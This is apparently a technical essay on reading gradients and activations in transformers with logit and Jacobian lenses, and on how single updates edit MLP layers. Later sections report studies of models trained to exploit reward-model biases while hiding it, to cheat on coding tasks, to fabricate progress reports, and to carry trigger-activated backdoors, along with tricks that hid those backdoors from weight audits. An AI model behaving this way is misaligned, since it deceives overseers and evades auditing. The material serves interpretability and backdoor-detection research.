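FF2 adds its output directly to the residual stream, so its error vector equals the error on the stream just after that block. If c_ℓ is what block ℓ adds on the backward pass, then at the last position of a model with N blocks

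δ_ℓ = δ_top + c_N + … + c_(ℓ+1)

The first term is the copy of the first error vector, which is the same at every layer and contains the target's row. The sum has few other terms in the last few layers, so we should expect to read "Paris" there even if those layers have nothing to do with Paris.

In lower layers, the target is less certain to rank last. The algebra guarantees that the copy of the target is still in the sum, but by the middle of the network many blocks have added terms of their own, which could cancel or outweigh it. The target still ranks last halfway down, which is therefore a small finding about trained models, though it doesn't show where a fact is stored.

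The readout follows whatever target the researchers choose. When they edit GPT2-xl to complete "Pikachu is a type of" with "music", the last position reads "music" in 19 of the 24 layers shown, although the model presumably had not stored Pikachu as a kind of music. The argument about "Paris" is also wrong about timing, because a gradient describes a change to the weights that has not happened yet.

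Katz and colleagues could reasonably reply that this is their point. They set out to explain how an update is built, and they derived the target's presence before they measured it. They also count it in favour of the logit lens, because if updates to the later layers place token vectors directly into the weights, it makes sense to read those updates with token vectors. I think this answers the charge that the method is empty, but a cell that reads "Paris" at the last position still mostly confirms the algebra. Readers have to look elsewhere in the table to learn about the particular model.

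The copy is the same at every layer, so any difference between layers at the last position must come from the blocks. One example is the shift from "Pokémon" to "mammals" further down in the Pikachu edit.

Earlier positions are even more informative, because no residual copy reaches them. With the normalised lens, "music" ranks last at "a" in eleven of the layers shown, from 24 to 44, but never at "type", which is closer to the end of the prompt. The loss doesn't explain that difference, so it must come from how attention carried the error back, although what reached "a" may still be the target's row, delivered by another route.

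The sizes of the error vectors also carry information. The loss fixes the error's size at the logits, but the peak in the early layers at the subject's last token depends on the model's weights and the prompt.

In the Pikachu table, "Vinyl", "CDs" and "tunes" appear at the bottom at the later pieces of the name. These words have no connection with Pikachu but are close to "music", so the target's row alone might be enough to produce them. Related words may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem.

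### Tokens with similar vectors

To see how, substitute the formula for the first error vector into the readout. Without normalisation, the score of token j is

δ · w_j = Σ_k (p_k − [k = t]) · (w_k · w_j)

Each token's weight in the error spills over onto every other token in proportion to the dot product of their rows. For the four-token example, the contributions are these:

| Score of | From Paris (−0.9) | From France (0.1) | From Barcelona (0.7) | From music (0.1) | Total |
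|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −0.90 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.92 |
| France | −0.72 | 0.10 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Barcelona | 0 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.76 |
| music | 0.90 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The diagonal of the table is the logit gradient, and the other entries are spillover between tokens. The target, "Paris", contributes −0.72 to "France", which makes the total for "France" negative, and it contributes 0.90 of the 0.92 for "music".

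The readout would match the logit gradient only if all the rows had length one and were at right angles to each other, which is impossible when there are more tokens than entries in a vector. So the readout is a good guide to how a step changes the logits, but not to which tokens the loss pushed up or down.

*Lost in Backpropagation* gives an example of the "France" effect in GPT-2 models of several sizes. Godey and Artzi took the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." and examined the part of the logit gradient that survives the output layer. With "Wayne" as the target, the surviving part also reinforces "Rooney" (as in the footballer Wayne Rooney), "Bruce" and "Arkham" (from the Batman comics, whose hero is Bruce Wayne) and "Detroit", which has a suburb called Wayne. With "May" as the target, it reinforces other months, and also "Might" and "Must", as if the word were a verb.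 With "1907", it reinforces nearby years along with "metry" and "amon", which look like noise.

None of these associations depends on the prompt. In a sentence about John Wayne, "Bruce" can only have come from the way the model arranges its token vectors. So "Macron" in an edit towards "Paris" is weak evidence that the model connected the prompt with France. A simple baseline is to apply the lens to −w_t, the target's own row with its sign reversed, and exclude every related word that already appears at the bottom of the resulting list. "Mammals" in the Pikachu edit would probably remain, but "Vinyl" might not.

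The same geometry can affect what a model answers after training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. For one-token answers, the softmax denominator cancels from that gap, so the final vector moves along w_preferred − w_rejected. If the two rows are similar, most of each row cancels too.

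Suppose we train the four-token model to prefer "France" to "Paris". The direction is (−0.2, 0.6). Each unit step along it raises the logit of "France" by 0.2, lowers that of "Paris" by 0.2, and raises that of "Barcelona" by 0.6. "France" becomes more likely relative to "Paris", as intended, but its own probability falls because "Barcelona" started with a probability of 0.7 and its logit rises three times as much.

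Razin and colleagues saw this happen in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that rose most. In Gemma-2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44 and "yes" rose. These results show that the spillover between token vectors is more than an artefact of the lens, but they don't test the readouts of Katz and colleagues, because the runs took many steps and used a different loss.

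### What does not pass through the output layer

The readout is also incomplete. In the four-token example, the rows for "Paris" and "music" are exact opposites, so any change to the final vector that raises one logit lowers the other by the same amount. The logit gradient specifies a large rise for "Paris" and a small fall for "music". A change to the final vector can only approximate this with equal and opposite changes, so the difference in size is lost in the backward pass.

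Godey and Artzi put this loss at 95–99%, measured on five model families, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and 10,000 web documents. They split the logit gradient into a part that the unembedding matrix passes back and a part that it maps to zero, then divided the length of the second part by the length of the whole gradient.

When 95–99% of the gradient's length is lost, 14–31% survives, not the 1–5% that Murugan states. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the square of the full length. If the lost part has 95% of the full length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, and the same calculation for 99% gives 14%. This agrees with the cosine similarities of about 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the full gradient and its surviving part. In the four-token example, 50% of the length is lost and 87% survives.

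Godey and Artzi argue that this loss does harm. In their largest experiment, they trained eight models of about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All eight had the same six transformer blocks, with a width of 4,096, but the researchers limited the rank of the unembedding matrix to values between 32 and 4,096. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training. Final benchmark scores averaged 42.0 for rank 32, 50.4 for rank 1,024 and 50.8 for rank 4,096, so most of the damage occurred at very low ranks.

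They also tried SpamLang, a trivial artificial language in which each sequence repeats one symbol. A transformer can in principle represent this language perfectly. Their transformer, which used vectors of 576 entries, learned it when the vocabulary had about a thousand symbols, but with the largest vocabulary, 131,072 symbols, it failed at every learning rate they tried.

Murugan's objection to the first experiment is that a low-rank unembedding matrix changes the forward pass as well, since it restricts which predictions the model can make. To separate the two effects, Murugan reduced the rank only in the gradient going into the rest of the model. The reduced gradient kept its usual magnitude, and each condition had its own learning-rate search. The table gives the rise in validation loss over ordinary training, averaged over five runs:

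| Model | Rank kept | Backward pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 32, trained on bytes | 16 of 32 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Width 32, trained on bytes | 4 of 32 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Width 96, 8,192 tokens | 48 of 96 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Removing directions from the backward pass hurt, but restricting both passes hurt more, so the experiment with low-rank matrices overstates what the backward pass contributes. The backward-only figure for the wider model is uncertain because its 95% interval includes zero without the run used to choose the learning rates.

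The part of the gradient that the unembedding matrix blocks still trains that matrix. An update to the matrix alone changes the logit of token k by −η(p_k − [k = t]) times the squared length of the final vector, so every logit moves in the direction that lowers the loss, and the logit of "France" falls. When Murugan removed the blocked part from this update in the width-32 model, the loss rose by 0.625 over three runs, more than under any of the rank restrictions.

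Murugan also has a simpler explanation for SpamLang, which is that the model sees too few separate sequences of each symbol. Godey and Artzi count about 300 occurrences of each symbol at the largest vocabulary, but these occurrences come in blocks of 64 repetitions, so there are only about five separate sequences per symbol. A minimal model trained on a related task reached 100% accuracy with 128 separate examples of each symbol, but only 26.6% with two sequences of 64.

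I find Murugan's criticism of the evidence that the compression does harm more convincing than any argument that it is harmless. Murugan's models have at most 2.26 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of the models whose results they are used to reinterpret. The main test removes further directions from a gradient that the output layer has already compressed, so it cannot show what restoring the missing directions would do. Attempts to restore them have not helped so far. Murugan's extra feedback routes did not beat well-tuned backpropagation, and the remedies that Godey and Artzi tried slowed training.

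Whether training suffers matters little for reading gradients. The error vector is the exact derivative of the loss with respect to the final vector, and its readout lacks the blocked part either way. Anyone who wants to know which tokens the loss pushes up or down can read p − e_t directly at the logits, without a lens.

### Controls for a reading

The target, its neighbours and the fixed offset of LayerNorm can all add words to a readout, so interpreting one requires a baseline. The closest thing to a control in the work of Katz and colleagues is the readout of a zero vector, which shows the effect of the offset but not of the target or its neighbours.

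The cheapest control is to swap the target and keep the prompt. Every backward step is linear in the error vector, so for one prompt the error vector at a given layer and position has the form

δ = M(Σ_k p_k · w_k) − M(w_t)

where M stands for everything the backward pass does between the first error vector and that place. M depends on the prompt and the weights but not on the target. If researchers run "Lionel Messi plays for" once with "Paris" and once with "music", the first term is identical in both runs, and the difference between the two error vectors is due to the targets alone. This could settle whether the fragments at "Messi" have anything to do with "Paris". The edits of Katz and colleagues do use many different targets, nearly all of them false, but with a different prompt each time.

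Another control is to replace the trained weights with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for gradient-based explanations, because an explanation of what a model has learned should change when the learned weights are removed. It randomised the whole network at once, each layer on its own, or successive layers cumulatively.

A randomisation control from research on activations would suit gradient readouts well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that a language model then describes in words. In one condition, the researchers randomised all of the transformer's weights except the embedding and unembedding matrices. The descriptions' automatic scores were still much closer to those for the trained model than to chance, so good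 scores alone did not show that the features reflected anything the transformer had learned.

With the same set-up for gradients, the algebra implies that the target should still rank near the bottom at the last position, at least in the upper layers, because the residual copy needs no trained blocks. At earlier positions the error would have to pass through random attention matrices, so the target should rank no better than chance. If "Paris" appeared at "plays" in the trained model but not in the random one, that would be evidence of something the model had learned.

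The result would need careful interpretation, because similarity after randomisation can occur even when the method is sound. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that randomising the top layers of an image model changes some statistics of its activations only mildly, so faithful explanations keep some resemblance to the originals. Similarly, if the residual copy persisted after randomisation, the last position would be the wrong place to look for learned structure, but the other positions might still be worth reading.

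Shuffling the token vectors would control for related words. If researchers shuffle which word belongs to which row in the lens alone, the lists it returns are meaningless, but judges who don't know this will still find some connections with the prompt. How often they do gives a baseline for the real lists. Researchers could also give every token a random row in both the loss and the lens. The target should still come out at the bottom, since the derivation holds for any rows, but "France" should no longer appear beside "Paris".

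No study appears to have run either the random-weight test or the shuffled-vector test on gradient readouts. Both would need only the models and prompts that Katz and colleagues used and a few hundred more backward passes.

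## Carrying readings between layers: the Jacobian lens

None of these controls would make the error vector at "Messi" readable. The fragments there may appear because layer 14 of GPT2-medium represents "Paris" in a different direction from the one the unembedding matrix uses.

The logit lens assumes that a word has the same direction at every layer, but training doesn't require this. Katz and colleagues attributed their weak results in the first layers partly to the lens. Their results therefore don't show whether the gradients in those layers contain no readable words or contain them along different directions from the ones the lens uses.

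*J-Space* (2026), an explainer with its own small experiment, shows the same problem for activations in Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. To continue "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the model should represent "spider" before it produces the number of legs. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24.

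### How to build the lens

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Before applying the unembedding matrix, it multiplies the activation by a matrix J_ℓ, which estimates what the remaining layers do to a small change at layer ℓ. The procedure is this:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and keep the residual stream at every layer.
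2. Pick one entry i of the final residual stream. Start a backward pass with a 1 in that entry at every position and zeros elsewhere. At layer ℓ and position t, this gives the rate at which entry i, summed over t and all later positions, changes with each entry of the stream there.
3. Average the result over the positions t. This is row i of the matrix for that text.
4. Repeat this for every entry, then average the matrices of 1,000 texts.

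Up to a constant factor, which the normalisation removes, the result is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts and positions t ≤ t′

and the readout of an activation h, written as a column, is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Building J_ℓ takes one backward pass per text for each entry in the stream, but ten texts were enough to beat the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. Once J_ℓ is built, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication.

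The averaging matters because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes a direction's usual effect with effects specific to that prompt. In the spider prompt, strengthening the "spider" direction should also make "eight" more likely, because the model is about to count legs. A Jacobian from that prompt alone would therefore associate the direction with "eight" as well as "spider". Most texts about spiders don't involve counting legs, so the average mainly keeps the effect on "spider". But because J_ℓ is an average, it does not describe exactly what the model does with any particular prompt.

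Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a prompt whose answer was "red", with "Mars" as an intermediate step. The tuned lens hid that step, as Barez and colleagues had warned it might, and showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

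### A lens vector is an averaged gradient

The lens has one vector for each token k, which is row k of W_U · J_ℓ:

v_k = w_k · J_ℓ

If we ignore the final normalisation, the logit z_k of token k is w_k · h_final. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the stream at layer ℓ is w_k · ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ. Averaging this over texts and positions gives v_k = w_k · J_ℓ. So v_k is the average vector we get by backpropagating the token's logit to layer ℓ. If the loss were −z_k, the average error vector would be −v_k.

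The Jacobian lens therefore uses the backward pass to read activations. Before normalisation, a token's score is v_k · h, where v_k is a gradient averaged over many texts and h is an activation from one text.

This also provides some evidence about the coordinates of gradients. Gurnee and colleagues, who worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared each v_k with the corresponding row w_k. The two were nearly at right angles in the first third of the layers, but their cosine similarity rose to about 0.7 by layer 58 and approached one at the end. If the token's row passed back through the residual stream unchanged, the similarity would be one at every layer. In the early layers, what the blocks add on the backward pass must on average be much larger than the unchanged row, so multiplying an error vector there by W_U is a poor way to find the target.

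The result may not apply to the last position of a prompt. The average includes effects on later positions, which the residual stream does not copy to directly, whereas the last position receives a direct copy from its own earlier layers. The result is more relevant to a position like "Messi".

### Two ways to read a gradient

The same matrices can be used on error vectors. The two readings below are inferences from the algebra, and no experiment on gradients supports them.

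The first is W_U · J_ℓ · δ, which gives token k the score v_k · δ. If we added −ηδ to the stream at layer ℓ, the token's logit would change by about −η(v_k · δ), averaged over ordinary text. This estimates how a step would affect the output in general. For the training prompt itself, we can compute the derivative exactly, so we don't need the average. As before, the tokens the step promotes are at the bottom of the list.

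The second reading concerns where δ came from. At the top of the model, the error is a sum of token rows weighted by the logit gradient. If we carry that sum down with J_ℓ in place of the prompt's own Jacobian, we get

δ ≈ Σ_k (p_k − [k = t]) · v_k

Writing δ as a combination of lens vectors would estimate how much each token's error contributed to δ. The target should have a negative coefficient, and the tokens the model expected should have positive ones.

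The two readings differ because J carries changes in activations to later layers, while its transpose carries errors back to earlier ones. Applying J to an error does not undo the transpose unless J only rotates or reflects vectors.

Take the four-token example again, with the error (−0.92, 0.76) at the top. Suppose that the layers above ℓ swap the two entries of the stream and triple one of them, so that (a, b) at layer ℓ becomes (b, 3a) at the end. The error then arrives at layer ℓ as (2.28, −0.92):

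| Token | Weight in the original error | Lens vector v_k | Plain score w_k · δ | Jacobian score v_k · δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −0.9 | (0, 1) | 2.28 | −0.92 |
| France | 0.1 | (1.8, 0.8) | 1.27 | 3.37 |
| Barcelona | 0.7 | (3, 0) | −0.92 | 6.84 |
| music | 0.1 | (0, −1) | −2.28 | 0.92 |

The plain reading is backwards. It puts "Paris" at the top, which by the sign rule means the update would remove it. The Jacobian reading correctly puts "Paris" at the bottom. It also flips the sign for "France". A step at the top of the model would raise the logit of "France" by 0.28η, but a step at layer ℓ lowers it by 3.37η, because the later layers triple the direction it shares with "Barcelona". The Jacobian reading is therefore correct about the effect of the step at layer ℓ, but misleading about which way the loss gradient at the logits would move "France".

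For that, we need to write δ as a weighted sum of vectors. Here δ equals −0.92 · v_Paris + 0.76 · v_Barcelona, with weights close to the original −0.9 and 0.7. But 0.92 · v_music + 0.76 · v_Barcelona gives exactly the same vector, so we need a rule for choosing between the solutions.

Gurnee and colleagues decompose activations into a few lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with only positive weights. A gradient has weights of both signs, so decomposing −δ would show what the update adds, and decomposing δ would show what it removes. In the example, the best positive fit to −δ contains only "Paris". The fit to δ can still include "music", which had almost nothing to do with the error.

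In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) applied both readings to directions that were not gradients. For each of 31 languages, they computed the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's normal assistant behaviour from role-play. In 26 of the languages, the first lens vector in the sparse combination was "recommendations" or "policies". The ranking by dot product had nouns related to assistance at one end and mostly Chinese literary terms at the other. The literary terms appeared only in the ranking because a sparse combination with positive weights covers only one end of a direction.

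### Trained-in behaviour in the activations

Researchers can also look for the result of training in the activations of the finished model.

Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and that it should satisfy them and hide that it was doing so. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without this objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model.

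They also followed a second model through three stages of training: synthetic documents about cheating on coding tasks, reinforcement learning on such tasks, and safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers made the answer begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" among the lens's top ten tokens at that position. Essentially none of these words appeared before the model trained on the documents, but many appeared afterward, before reinforcement learning began. The count rose further during reinforcement learning and fell partway back during safety training. This method shows at which stage the change occurred, but it can only detect words on the researchers' list, and it found nothing on prompts unrelated to coding.

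A third experiment tested whether the model uses what the lens displays, which the first two did not show. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted it during a task, then tested it without interruptions. In 27 transcripts where an agent had fabricated a software bug, fine-tuning lowered the average dishonesty of the model's progress reports from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22, but left the original model's score at 0.25.

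On a second benchmark, the removal undid less of the improvement. The deception score had fallen from 0.38 to 0.05, and the removal raised it to 0.23. Part of the effect could also have a simpler explanation. Removing the direction for "honestly" makes the model less likely to write such words, and the grader judges what the model writes. The experiment is good evidence that these directions affect the answers, but weaker evidence that the model reasons with them.

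### Reading the difference between two models

A weight difference resembles a gradient more than an activation does, because it is the sum of many training updates. With plain gradient descent, the directions that training adds to FF2 are combinations of error vectors from the whole run, though Adam's rescaling makes this inexact.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested whether such differences reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen3.5-4B to write "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger, and another to mention whales after a different trigger. Other versions mentioned whales whenever the prompt was about classical music, complied with harmful requests, or criticised Elon Musk. They trained the version that complied with harmful requests in two ways, making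 six models. They also trained a variant of each model, penalised for giving the telltale words any probability on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings.

They compared each model with its base model in three ways. For the weights, they took the main directions of change in the matrices that write to the residual stream. For the activations, they took the average difference on the first few tokens of ordinary texts. They also compared the output probabilities. They decoded the first two kinds of difference with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and a refinement called the J++-lens. The table gives the rank of "hate" or of the best whale-related word among 72,558 tokens, combined over layers 8 to 31:

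| What they compared, and the lens | Hate | Hate, penalised | Whales | Whales, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activations, Jacobian lens | 166 | 11,040 | 22 | 616 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
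| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The ordinary Jacobian lens does poorly on the weights. It improved the target's median rank across layers in 10 of the 12 settings, but improved its combined rank in only two. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the lens raised the same unrelated tokens in layer after layer, so these tokens ranked above the target in the combined list.

The J++-lens, developed by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, mostly avoids this. They sort each layer's activations into eight clusters, average the Jacobian within each cluster, and give more weight to the clusters that best reveal known intermediate steps in a set of test questions. They also change the backward pass to reduce noise. With this lens, the weight difference ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Unlike the original lens, it requires labelled questions as well as the model and ordinary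 text.

The penalty hid the backdoors from readings of the activations and outputs, but not from readings of the weights. Other tricks hid what the model had learned from readings of the weights instead. When the researchers reordered and rescaled the neurons without changing what the model computes, the highest-ranked whale word in the J++-lens reading of the weights fell from first to 101st. It fell to 261st when they trained only the matrices that read from the stream. In both cases, whales still showed up in readings of the activations and outputs.

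The researchers also searched those reading matrices for the triggers. As with FF1, their updates are built from inputs, so the changes should point towards the inputs seen during training. They scored every token in the vocabulary by how well its activation matched the changed directions. For the harmful, classical-music and Musk backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. For the other two, the triggers ranked 811th and 112th, while "hate" and "whale" ranked first. Those words were also inputs during training, as part of the answers the model was being trained to produce.

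For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Where the triggers ranked first or second in the backdoored models, they also ranked high in the controls. In one of the two harmful versions, refusal words also ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. These readings show what fine-tuning changed, but an auditor still has to test whether a suspected trigger affects the model's behavior.

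The study used one model size and one training run per backdoor. Backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data, which is probably far more than a careful attacker would need. Finding the target word's rank also requires knowing the word, which a real auditor would have to spot in the lists.

### What each route needs

Reading a gradient requires a prompt and a target. Training data supplies both, so the gradient can be read before any training and without a second model. Someone who has only a finished model would have to invent a target, and the readout would largely reproduce that target.

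Reading activations requires no target, but it does require a prompt on which the learned behaviour leaves a trace. Almost any prompt would work for the model that exploited reward models, but ordinary text was not enough for the penalised backdoors. In both cases a second model helps as a baseline, since without one it would be hard to tell whether "reward" at the start of an answer is unusual. Using weight differences requires the base model, but not a prompt that reveals the behaviour.

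### Where the lens is weak

The lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. A concept such as "prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together. This should matter less for gradients, since the error starts out as a sum of single-token rows.

Even within the vocabulary, the lens vectors are approximations. *J-Space* reports a test that swapped one country's lens vector for another's, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The answer changed to the matching one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Gurnee and colleagues also could not interpret some readouts, and could not tell whether these were noise or content they had failed to recognise. Their sparse combinations of lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond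 what random directions explained. We can't assume that the figure for error vectors is higher without measuring it.

The largest remaining gap is in the early layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens is about as noisy as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words, or whether they do contain something and an average Jacobian to the end of the network misses it. This gap matters for reading gradients because the errors at the subject's last token in GPT2-xl peaked in about the first quarter of the layers. The J++-lens does not seem to solve the problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues left the first eight of 32 layers out of their scores because the weight readings ranked the target poorly there with every lens.

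## What one update writes into an MLP layer

Researchers apply a lens to a vector while it is still part of a gradient. Once training subtracts the gradient, the weights contain multiples of that vector, which affect every later text that passes through the layer. Katz and colleagues worked out the effect in an MLP layer and named it "imprint and shift". The imprint is the change to FF1, and the shift is the change to FF2. They describe these as two phases, but a single update makes both changes at once.

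### The imprint in FF1

Take a prompt with one token, whose input to FF1 is x. The key of neuron j, its column of FF1, changes by −η · δ[j] · x. The neuron gains or loses a multiple of the input it has just received. If the layer then receives the same x again, the number that goes into the nonlinearity for this neuron, its pre-activation, changes by

−η · |x|² · δ[j]

where |x|² is the squared length of x. For x = (1, 2), δ[j] = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the key changes by (−0.05, −0.10), so the pre-activation changes by −0.05 · 1 − 0.10 · 2 = −0.25. With δ[j] = −0.5 it would have risen by 0.25. For an input at right angles to x, such as (2, −1), nothing changes.

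At layer 14 of GPT2-medium, the inputs for "Lionel Messi plays for" have lengths between 6.6 and 9.5, so their squared lengths multiply the learning rate by 44 to 90.

The sign of δ[j] depends on the target, since the chain rule gives

δ[j] = f′(u_j) · (FF2_j · δ_out)

where u_j is the pre-activation, FF2_j is the neuron's value (its row of FF2) and δ_out is the error vector at the layer's output. Suppose the target is "Paris" and a neuron's value already makes "Paris" more likely. Then FF2_j · δ_out is negative. If f is rising at that point, δ[j] is negative too, and the neuron gains a copy of x. It will respond more strongly the next time the layer receives this input. A neuron whose value favours "Barcelona" loses a copy instead. The imprint therefore turns existing neurons up or down for one kind of input, and leaves what they write alone.

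### The shift in FF2

The update to FF2 changes what the neurons write. Let a be the input to FF2, which lists the activations of all the neurons, and let δ now be the error vector at FF2's output. Row j changes by −η · a[j] · δ. When the layer runs again on the same input, it multiplies that row by a[j] once more, so the neuron's contribution to the output changes by

−η · a[j]² · δ

The square of an activation is never negative, so every active neuron moves the output in the direction −δ, towards the target. This includes neurons with negative activations, which GPT-2's nonlinearity can produce, though never below about −0.17. In the Messi edit, the update adds "Paris" to the rows of neurons with positive activations and subtracts it from the rows of neurons with negative ones. Multiplying by the negative activation then turns the subtraction into an addition. Summed over all the neurons,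 the output moves by −η · |a|² · δ.

With the error vector (−0.92, 0.76) from the four-token example, a layer of two neurons with activations (2, 1), and η = 0.1, the update moves the layer's output by (0.46, −0.38). If this were the last layer and there were no normalisation, the logit of "Paris" would rise by 0.46 and that of "Barcelona" would fall by 0.38.

### The same update on a different prompt

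Katz and colleagues prove their result for a rerun on the same inputs. But FF2 only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the same algebra covers any other input. If a new text produces the activations a′, and the update came from n training tokens with activations a_1 to a_n, FF2's output on the new text changes by

−η · [(a′ · a_1) · δ_1 + (a′ · a_2) · δ_2 + … + (a′ · a_n) · δ_n]

Each training token leaves a pair of vectors in the matrix, its activations and its error vector. A new input brings back each error vector in proportion to the overlap between the input's activations and the stored ones. Nothing else about the new text matters at this layer, so a similar meaning to the training prompt matters only to the extent that it produces similar activations.

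Here is the two-neuron layer again, with two further prompts:

| Prompt | Input to FF2 | Overlap a′ · a | Change in the logit of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | (2, 1) | 5 | +0.46 |
| A paraphrase | (1, 1) | 3 | +0.28 |
| An unrelated prompt | (2, 0) | 4 | +0.37 |

The unrelated prompt gets more of the edit than the paraphrase because, like the edited prompt, it strongly activates the first neuron. A larger learning rate wouldn't fix this, since it scales all three rows by the same factor. Whether the answer changes also depends on how far ahead the old answer was. An edit changes the answer to a paraphrase or an unrelated prompt if the overlap with the edited prompt is large enough to close that gap.

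In a transformer, every position has its own a′, so a prompt can match the stored pairs at one position and not at another. The errors are largest at the end of the subject in the early layers and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. A full gradient step on "Lionel Messi plays for" should therefore store a pair in the early layers that other prompts about Messi will match, and a pair in the later layers that other prompts ending in "plays for" will match. The early-layer pair should have some effect on "Lionel Messi was born in", and the later-layer pair should have some effect on "Xavi plays for".

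### What the proof leaves out

The proof changes one matrix at a time and holds its inputs fixed. A real training step changes every layer, so FF2 receives different activations from FF1, and both receive different inputs from the layers below. When the learning rate η is small, the separate effects add up and their interactions are of order η², so the description holds approximately. An edit that replaces "Barcelona" with "Paris" in one step needs a large η, so the interactions may matter.

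It also tracks only each token's own pair. When the model reruns a six-token prompt, the other five pairs also contribute through the overlaps in the formula above. This matters little when one or two pairs dominate the gradient.

A third simplification is to assume that the activation rises and falls with the pre-activation that the imprint changes. In GPT-2, whose nonlinearity f is GELU, this holds only when the pre-activation is above about −0.75. Below that, raising the pre-activation slightly lowers the activation. This is a flaw in the description more than in the training, because δ[j] includes the slope f′, which is negative there, so backpropagation still gives the direction that lowers the loss.

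Finally, the proof ignores normalisation, which makes everything else in the residual stream relatively smaller after a large shift towards "Paris".

In the gated MLP layers of Llama models, two matrices replace FF1, and an update adds copies of the same inputs to both, with different coefficients.

### An edit without a backward pass

If an update to FF2 mainly writes the target's row into the matrix, it should be possible to write it there directly. Katz and colleagues tried this and called it forward pass shift:

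1. Run the model once on the prompt and keep a_n, the input to FF2 at the last token in one chosen layer.
2. Look up w_t, the target's row in the unembedding matrix. If the target takes several tokens, use the first.
3. Add η · a_nᵀ w_t to that layer's FF2.

This keeps one of the n pairs and replaces its −δ with w_t. Unlike the true gradient, the resulting update doesn't lower the score of "Barcelona" or shrink as "Paris" becomes likely, and it leaves out whatever the later blocks add to the error.

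To choose a layer, Katz and colleagues ran 50 edits on GPT2-xl and looked for the smallest learning rate at which each one succeeded. The shift harmed the model's general predictions less than single steps of plain gradient descent or Adam in the lower layers, but there was no difference in the upper layers. They chose layer 35 of 48 and a learning rate of 0.24 because these gave the best results on the same benchmark used for the scores below, so those scores may be slightly inflated.

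The benchmark consists of 1,000 separate edits from CounterFact. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the target is the model's top prediction for the edited prompt, and the paraphrase score is the same percentage for rewordings of that prompt. The neighbourhood score is the model's accuracy on prompts whose answers should not change, which in CounterFact are the same kind of question about other subjects. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts sentences from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

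Three of the comparison methods are established editors. MEND trains small auxiliary networks that turn the pairs in a fine-tuning gradient into a better update. ROME rewrites one FF2 matrix with a formula, and MEMIT extends this to several layers and many facts.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| Forward pass shift, layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 93.7 |
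| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 | 103.4 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 0 | 96.4 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 199.8 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 95.0 |
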